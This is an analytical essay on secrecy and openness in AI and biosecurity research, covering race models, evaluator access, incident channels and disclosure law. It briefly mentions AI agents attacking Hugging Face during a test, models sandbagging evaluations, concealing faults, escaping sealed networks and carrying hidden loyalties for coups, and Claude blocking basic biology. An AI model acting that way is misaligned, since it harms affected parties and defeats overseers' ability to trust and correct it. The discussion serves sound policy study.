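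Several of the other experts would handle most secrets this way. One would give national security professionals the details, describe the risks to other biosecurity researchers in more general terms, and perhaps not discuss misuse with the public at all. Another worried that public discussion would draw attackers' attention to biological weapons and preferred to tell only the people who needed to know.

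The wartime secrecy orders provide some evidence that discussion within a trusted group can recover part of what is lost through secrecy. Government research contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. Gross found that longer secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to the contractors' inventions, though it did affect citations to other applicants' inventions. But the contractors also had a government customer to pay for further work, so sharing may not fully explain the difference.

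A trusted group is less likely to benefit from newcomers' contributions. In the mouse study, most of the extra research came from scientists who had not worked with those mice before, and a gatekeeper might not have thought to invite them. The first expert made a similar complaint about small groups whose members have much the same background.

Secrecy can also keep vetted people from talking to one another. In the early years of the Cold War, many senior American officials did not know how many nuclear weapons their country had. During the 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which planned how to use those weapons, did not share all its intelligence with analysts at RAND, even though they had security clearances. This made it easy for the Command to dismiss their criticism of its plans.

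Private discussion is also a poor way to persuade sceptics. One expert chose to publicise the danger shown by the horsepox experiment because governments could have acted on it but were paying too little attention. Officials can be briefed in private, but they usually have to justify spending on new defences to legislators and voters who have not seen the evidence.

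## Does secrecy secure a lead or speed a race?

A government may accept all the drawbacks of secrecy if it expects to stay ahead of a dangerous rival. The argument for seeking a national advantage assumes that being ahead makes people safer. But a rival that cannot see what the leader is doing may fear the worst and speed up its own work. Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends partly on whether the leader hides how to build a technology or how much progress it has made.

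### How openness narrows a lead

Bostrom made the best-known argument that openness could make an AI race more dangerous. If every developer can use the same algorithms and code, developers will differ mainly in their computing power and data. More of them will then be close to the front, and the leader will have a smaller lead.

A developer that is barely ahead might lose its lead to someone less careful if it paused for safety work, as Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead also implies. Bostrom was thinking of work that might take six months and that nobody can finish until the rest of the system works. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

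A narrow lead also makes it hard for a developer to accept a safer system that performs worse. If safe AI ran 100 times slower than unsafe AI, a developer far ahead could use the slower system while looking for something better, but rivals would soon overtake a developer with only a slight lead.

Openness makes it less likely that one developer will control advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agreed that openness would probably have this effect, but he described a case in which it could help a small group take control. If only one last idea is missing, a small team in an open field can find it and combine it with what everyone else has published. In a closed field, the team would have to make all the earlier discoveries itself, which favours large organisations.

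He was also unsure that many owners of advanced AI would be safer than one. If some future weapon is cheap to use and very expensive to defend against, every extra owner adds to the danger, and a smaller group could agree on limits more easily.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods partly because outsiders can correct developers' bias towards thinking their systems are safe. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about whether a system works, since they soon notice if it doesn't work. He favoured openness about goals because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to hurry. He had mixed feelings about openness about capabilities, which would help society prepare but might intensify the race.

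The effect of openness also depends on its timing. Methods published many years before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. But a developer that plans to become secretive later cannot use its present openness as a promise to keep sharing. OpenAI began by promising to publish its work, but by 2023 it was withholding even the size of GPT-4.

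### A race in which safety slows you down

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed the same worry mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

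Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and one is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing a level just under 0.2. The rival would do so, because it gets nothing from losing and this gives it an almost 20% chance of success. The leader is secure only if it lowers its own safety level to 0.3, since its rival would then have to abandon every precaution just to draw level. The leader then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead is only 0.05, the chance of disaster is 95%.

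In general, when the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses

s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety, so a lead of 0.3 then leaves a 40% chance of disaster instead of 70%.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take less care. If teams do not know even their own capability, they all choose s = μ / (en). In both cases, s cannot exceed 1. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have. A higher μ means that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

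| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows nothing thinks it has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, so cutting them would often spoil a victory it could have had safely. But a developer can hardly avoid learning what its own models can do, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. At full enmity, telling the teams about each other never helps and often makes a disaster more likely. With less enmity and a narrow range of capability, telling them reduces the risk of disaster from 56% to 42%.

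Publishing methods instead brings the teams' capabilities closer together, which the model represents as a reduction in their range, μ. Suppose two bitter rivals start with a μ of 4 and each knows only its own capability. Revealing their capabilities to each other would raise the chance of disaster from 8% to 23%. If they also shared methods until μ fell to 1, the chance would rise to 67%. If openness then let three more teams join them, it would reach 83%.

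These percentages are not forecasts. Full enmity is an extreme assumption, because a government would have to consider a rival's safe success no better than a catastrophe that also struck its own people. The model also assumes that everyone knows exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, but real AI developers disagree, and one that sees little danger may cut corners even with a long lead.

### When luck matters

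Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete, and the one that is behind may still get lucky. How often this happens depends on the decisiveness of the race, m. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

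With an advantage of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and sacrifice safety to win. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities made the race safer when m, which measures how strongly a lead determines the winner, was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above. Armstrong and colleagues' "curse of too much information" therefore applies mainly when a small lead almost settles the outcome.

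Leads in AI have lasted only months so far, and none has settled the race, which suggests that a lead is not yet very decisive. If so, developers should probably reveal what their models can do. That could change once AI does most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Nobody can measure in advance how decisive a lead will be, so a policy of openness about capabilities would need regular review.

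The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because neither state can then make itself safe by being careful. AI developers are already in this position. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the attack did not depend on the company winning a race.

But a larger lead is not always safer. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger shared by two bitter enemies can fall when the weaker state catches up, presumably because it is no longer desperate and has less reason to take risks.

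### Two misjudged races

Both formal models assume that states that don't know a rival's capability still have a correct idea of what it is likely to be, but real governments have sometimes been badly wrong about this.

The United States began work on an atomic bomb largely because refugee scientists feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to support uranium research. In 1947, he said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (Newsweek, quoted in Emery-Xu and colleagues).

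But when the Allies learned that Germany was behind, the project continued and only Rotblat left. News that a rival is behind probably helps most before a government has spent heavily and found other reasons to continue.

The secrecy of the Manhattan Project may have slowed the race, because it gave German officials no reason to reconsider their belief that nobody would finish a bomb during the war. If Roosevelt had announced the project in 1942, Germany might have tried harder to build one.

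In the missile race of the 1950s, secrecy let the Soviet Union pretend to be stronger than it was. In October 1957 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and few foreigners could check. He hoped that an apparent lead would make the Americans give way. Instead, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

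Revealing the truth did not end the race either. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead his country was, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

Secrecy does sometimes prevent a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without announcing them, and no rival hurried to match it. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States launched its own within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases cannot confirm it, but they suggest that secrecy works best when rivals suspect nothing. American and Chinese leaders already suspect each other of racing towards superintelligence,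 so AI resembles the German bomb and the missile gap more than South Africa's weapons program.

### Training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about AGI would intensify the race. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he explained why he had changed his mind. He now thought that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project, noting that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project even though it was hidden from Congress.

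Secrecy would then mainly exclude people who could help or object. Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, while using it to build still better systems. A few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to believe. They would invite few outside experts, because any of them might leak information.

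He worried most about faults that an AI system tries to conceal. A hurried team that missed even one might not get a chance to correct it. The Manhattan Project faced a similar decision when some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A few colleagues did the calculations in secret and concluded it would not. They were right, but they understood the physics far better than anyone understands what happens inside a large AI model.

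Even if the AI did what its makers intended, they would have extraordinary power over everyone else. Kokotajlo thought well-meaning people might be tempted to keep that power, for example because they feared being put on trial for the reckless risks they had taken earlier.

He therefore proposed that companies publish what their newest systems can do, along with a "safety case", a detailed argument that the systems are not endangering the public. Employees could criticise it openly. At least 10,000 outside researchers could test the systems through a monitored online service, but the weights would stay secret.

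Kokotajlo's claim that announcements hardly affect the race is the weakest part of this argument. China may have excellent spies, but a smaller company probably does not, and it could learn from an announcement that a new approach works. Giving 10,000 people access would also create more opportunities to distil the model. Despite these objections, his argument about oversight seems right, though he said he was not confident of his conclusions. Publishing a safety case and a list of test scores might gain rivals a few weeks, but it would also let thousands of researchers look for a fault that a few dozen had missed.

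### What an agreement to slow down has to reveal

Kokotajlo thinks a serious slowdown will require an international agreement. No party will keep such an agreement for long unless it can tell whether the others are keeping it.

Suppose a developer gains 10 if everyone pauses, loses 20 if it pauses while a rival secretly continues, and gets 0 if it does not pause. If it thinks the rival is 50% likely to cheat, pausing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so it carries on. Now suppose inspectors would catch 80% of cheating early enough for the developer to resume work without loss. Pausing is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 3, so the developer pauses, even though it still thinks the rival is 50% likely to cheat.

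Inspectors would need to learn how capable a developer's newest models are, how much computing power it uses, and whether it is training any undeclared models. They could report all this without explaining how the models work. If inspections revealed a developer's methods, a rival that was behind could use them to catch up, so the leader would have less reason to sign an agreement. Safety methods are the exception, since everyone benefits when a rival uses them.

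In practice, capabilities and methods are harder to separate. An inspector may have to look at how a company trained a model to check that the model is not deliberately doing badly on tests. Inspectors should therefore have access to more information than they report.

Both formal models also give a reason to combine disclosure with limits, since two developers who learn they are almost level may each cut corners unless they have already agreed not to. *The IAEA Solution* describes another kind of bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty works roughly this way, offering help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up the bomb.

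### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

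Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except that they cannot see user data, legal data or the design of the models. METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic cannot forbid this, but it can ask METR to remove information in categories defined in advance.

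This is close to what an agreement to slow down would need, since outsiders learn about risks without publishing the methods. But Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw the access at any time.

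Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another problem. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

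OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access Altman had promised.

The evaluators could still make a later slowdown easier, because companies are learning how to give outsiders access without revealing their methods. For now, the evaluators examine each company's own safety practices. They cannot assure a company that its competitors are keeping to an agreed pace until the companies agree on one, and even then a Chinese developer may not believe an American nonprofit.

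### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments have made a smaller start. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

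In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China also expected to exchange the best ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He planned to advance the talks around another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Testing methods are among the safest things for rivals to share. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

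If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, the Chinese government might mistake the break-in for an attack. A quick call through the incident channel could keep it from retaliating. But governments can only share incidents they know about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to share. Even then, reports could come late, since OpenAI itself took weeks to find out about the incident in the Medicare case.

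Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two governments can manage. He thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and the race models also suggest that restraint is hardest in that situation.

A warning about an incident also reveals something about capability. A government may be tempted not to report that its AI system escaped from a sealed network, because the report would show its rival that it has a system able to do so. The two countries could make such reports easier by agreeing in advance that they must include what the system did, what it might affect and how to stop it, but not how it was trained.

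## Who should decide what is withheld?

Readers of an AI incident summary have to trust whoever decided what to leave out. The problem is worse when a scientist, government or company says a whole result is too dangerous to publish, because the best evidence for that claim is usually the withheld result.

An American lawsuit shows how a claim that information must stay secret can go unchecked. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia and killed nine people, including three civilians. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force withheld it because the plane had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report, though the judges could have read it in private. In 2000 a victim's daughter found a declassified copy online. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and revealed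 almost nothing about the secret equipment. A later court still refused to reopen the case, because the Air Force might also have worried about revealing how the bomber worked.

Scientists sometimes ask for the same kind of trust. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations in which leading chatbots had given advice relevant to biological attacks. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt thought other conversations were too dangerous to share. Esvelt may be right, but readers can judge only the conversations he released, which are presumably less alarming.

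Outsiders can sometimes check the reasoning behind a claim without seeing the secret information. In 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution against biological and other weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, could then examine whether AI companies' publicly described tests measure that danger. Describing a test usually reveals much less than publishing its answers.

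### Four possible deciders

| Who decides | What they know | What may bias them | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Most about the result, often little about attackers | They earn credit by publishing, and attention by warning of danger | Colleagues and funders, usually afterwards |
| Journals | The paper and what its reviewers think | They want striking papers but no scandal | Almost nobody |
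| Governments | Most about attackers | Officials want to avoid leaks and embarrassment | Courts and legislators, if they can see the material |
| Companies | How customers use their products, and what unreleased models can do | They want profits and a reputation for safety | Regulators, where a law applies |

Researchers understand their own results best, but they seldom ask hostile outsiders to check them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%.

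Journals are poorly prepared to judge whether a paper is dangerous. When the bioethicist David Resnik and his colleagues surveyed biomedical journals in 2011, fewer than one in ten said they had a written policy on dual-use research. Editors can ask for advice, but the American biosecurity board reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers within four months.

Governments have intelligence about attackers that nobody else has, but they classify far too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of all classification was unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said the same of three-quarters of the classified material he had read. Both estimates are insiders' impressions. A federal appeals panel has released all or part of well over half the documents people have asked it to review, though people probably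 appeal mainly when they suspect a mistake.

The historian Matthew Connelly and his colleagues trained algorithms on nearly a million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s. The algorithms could identify about 90% of the classified cables from features such as their subject. Among the cables the algorithms got wrong, the team found many that officials had classified needlessly, but also many sensitive ones that they had left unclassified. Officials are therefore inconsistent as well as too cautious.

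Career incentives can explain this caution. Suppose an official's career suffers 100 units of damage for releasing something harmful, but only one unit for classifying something harmless. The official does best to classify anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If classifying something harmless did 25 units of damage instead, the threshold would rise to 20%.

Officials can also withhold information to avoid embarrassment. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, argued that newspapers should not publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any sign that publication had harmed national security, and that officials who classify documents mostly want to avoid embarrassing the government. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in the same case that "when everything is classified, then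 nothing is classified", meaning that classifying too much weakens protection for the secrets that matter.

### When commercial secrecy passes for safety

A company can often cite safety as its reason for keeping a secret that also protects its profits. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety in its technical report as reasons for withholding the model's size and training methods. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

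In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said the company had imposed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and required researchers to persuade several colleagues before releasing anything. One person said the company had blocked research that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than its rivals. It had also reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look like retaliation.

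Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it suppressed papers on security flaws, and said it gave the makers of faulty products time to fix them before publication. Allowing time for a fix is a good reason to delay a paper about a flaw, but it would not justify hiding an unflattering comparison. A six-month embargo on strategic work looks commercially motivated, because a method too dangerous to publish does not usually become safe in that time.

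AI companies have also become less open about more ordinary information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of openness. The average was 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models, such as their size and the kinds of input they accept. The researchers changed the measures and made some stricter, which may explain part of the fall. But only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to report on themselves, compared with 74% the year before.

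The index doesn't measure why companies withhold information, but the subjects they withhold suggest a motive. They score badly on where their training data came from, including questions of copyright and personal information. Publishing a list of licences would hardly help anyone build a weapon, so legal and commercial worries are a more likely explanation. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about such things. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights but scored only 32 and 26.

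A similar dispute concerns Stardust, an Israeli-American company that wants to cool the Earth by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. If the particles had harmful side effects, every country could suffer. When Stardust raised $60 million in October 2025, it had not published what its particles were made of. It said that it needed to secure patents first but would then publish its results for other scientists to check, and that it would deploy the particles only for governments. The climate scientists David Keith and Daniele Visioni doubted its safety claims and argued that a company with investors to repay should not lead this research.

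Patents are an ordinary reason for a short delay, and Stardust was fairly honest in giving it. But a company that asks the public to believe a particle is safe should let independent scientists test it before lobbying governments to buy it. The scientists could sign confidentiality agreements that last until the company files its patents.

Some restrictions are hard to challenge because users may not know about them. In June 2026, AI researchers accused Anthropic of quietly limiting how much Claude Fable 5 would help with their work. Fortune (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, told his readers the company had withdrawn his access "in an under the table fashion". Scientists can appeal a clear refusal or use another tool, but if they are given a deliberately worse answer, they may think their experiment is at fault.

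### Anthropic's five biology cases

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It included five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One group wanted help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade immunity. The others were working on bird flu, relatives of smallpox, a collection of animal venoms and the redesign of lethal toxins.

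All five had got around rules that block Claude in certain countries, and Anthropic said they had also tried to disguise their research. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities. But it acknowledged that it could not "assert that they intended harm" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims (The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Withholding these details protects people who may be innocent, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the accusation.

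Several scientists told *Science* that the evidence was weaker than it sounded. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a summary of the *Science* article, reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen considered much or all of the work basic biology. He said Claude could block even a request to compare the genomes of two Ebola strains. The biosafety specialist David Gillum asked how much power private companies should have over which research AI may support. Wain-Hobson quotes another objection from the article, that a company could decide research was dangerous and "just shut it down".

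Wain-Hobson replied that academics would be no better at deciding, since they had defended the H5N1 experiments. He also thought conscientious scientists would not hide who they were. But Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, pointed out that people in a blocked country might disguise their location simply because they wanted the best tools. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that a link to a military institute did not prove the research was for weapons, since the American military also studies diseases that could threaten its troops. He would want to know about the scientists' publications, institutions and funding before judging whether the work belonged to a weapons programme.

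Published accounts differ on what one group was trying to do. Gounder writes that it wanted to help viruses related to smallpox evade immunity, while Dnews describes a search for mutations that would make a virus less harmful to mice. A reviewer would need the funding application to decide which description is fairer.

Anthropic has a strong claim to know things that others do not because, as it pointed out, AI companies see how people use their models and governments often cannot (Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). But an intelligence agency could answer Koblentz's questions better. It would be sensible for companies to block urgent risks and for governments to investigate the people involved.

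Anthropic also had mixed incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*), and reports like the one it published can make a product look both powerful and responsible. But the report also included details that weaken its own argument, which is some evidence of good faith. In the bird flu case, for example, Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was "primarily clerical" (quoted in Wain-Hobson, *Anthropic Park*).

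For now, Anthropic's power to stop research is limited. The chikungunya group turned to another AI model when Claude refused, and the operator of the banned accounts regained access within days. The objection will become stronger if scientists come to depend on a few AI models that all refuse the same questions. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the American government to give scientists access to Claude Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*). The programme would answer much of Andersen's complaint if scientists who were denied access could appeal to someone outside the company.

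No American law required Anthropic to block these requests or report them. Tom Inglesby, whom Gounder quotes, praised the company for doing both but thought it a serious problem that its efforts were voluntary. A company can also change its own rules. When Anthropic weakened a central safety promise in early 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety".

### Secret capabilities and political power

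Secrecy also matters when the people who decide what to withhold could use what they withhold. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in a democracy. Coups have always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that protection.

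They describe three routes. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him personally. A developer could secretly train a model to serve the developer, and the model could pass this loyalty on to the systems it helps build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Secrecy helps with all three, because other institutions can't prepare for abilities or look for loyalties that they don't know might exist.

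Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to share information about what their systems can do, give several independent institutions access to those systems and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. An obvious objection is that every extra person with access could leak the weights or misuse the model. If a model could help someone seize a government, giving copies to many organisations would be reckless.

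The reply is a good argument for guarding the weights, but a weak one for hiding what the model can do. Congress, the courts and a rival political party could all learn that a company has a superhuman hacking system without receiving a copy. They could also use some of its abilities for defence through a monitored online service. Checking a model for hidden loyalties is harder, because inspectors may need to study the weights and training records. A few inspectors could do so inside the company's secure buildings, which adds some risk of a leak but much less than handing out copies.

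### Recording a claim or testing it

Navaie proposes a procedure for withholding results in AI safety research. A committee of at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would consider each proposed restriction. The members would have to state in writing who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether removing details or limiting access would be enough, how much to release, and when to reconsider. If any answer is missing, they should refuse the restriction.

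Navaie proposes a public log that would list the kinds of material withheld, the level of restriction, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed the decision. Anyone could challenge a decision, and a new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review it. The American body that will review pathogen research must also publish its members' names, but Navaie would attach names to individual decisions.

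The log alone only records a claim of danger. The committee and those hearing an appeal could expose a false claim because they see the withheld material. But the lead researcher has an obvious interest in the outcome, and a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge were proprietary. Navaie would still require a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Nobody has yet tested the procedure, and he acknowledges that a laboratory that adopted it alone would bear burdens its rivals avoid. He suggests that journals, funders or regulators require it of everyone.

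He also proposes checking a random sample of important safety claims, so that laboratories could not choose which ones outsiders examine. Reviewers could sample restrictions in the same way. If they examined 10% of them, a company that made one false claim of danger would probably not be caught, but one that made 20 would have an 88% chance of being caught.

Expiry dates can eventually expose a false claim. Under an American order from 2009, officials who classify a document must normally set a date for its release, usually within ten years, and most records become public after 25 years unless an exemption applies. Nuclear weapons secrets are outside this system. A review date, as in Navaie's scheme, is weaker than a release date because a committee can keep renewing the restriction. But a release date is too risky for information about something like a virus that would still be dangerous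 in 25 years, so a new group of reviewers should have to justify each renewal there.

Outside reviewers with security clearances can test a claim much sooner. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records. Officials then credited the agency's surveillance with helping to disrupt more than 50 plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, read the classified evidence. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The officials' claim was about usefulness, but reviewers could check a claim of danger in the same way.

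Such reviewers need protection from the people they examine. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to function normally. AI companies can also end an evaluator's access, but outsiders can learn a lot when a company cooperates, as METR's and Redwood Research's reports on the Hugging Face attack show.

California has made some disclosure by AI companies compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

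- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, including what part outside evaluators played;
- regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Much of the definition of such an incident requires a death or injury, so a dangerous escape that hurt nobody might not count. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

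California lets a company remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, along with details whose release would endanger public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version for five years. These rules mostly just put the company's claim of danger on record, because nobody outside has to compare the two versions. But they make a later investigation much easier, and California could test such claims by having independent experts read a random sample of the full documents.

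Some employees already know what their company is hiding, so they can expose a false claim without waiting for an inspection, but they need to be able to do so safely. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. SB 53 protects staff who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

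The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which appears to cover exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. A safety researcher who knew that her company was using an invented danger to protect a trade secret could therefore report it to California's attorney general. She would have less protection if she took the same evidence to a newspaper.
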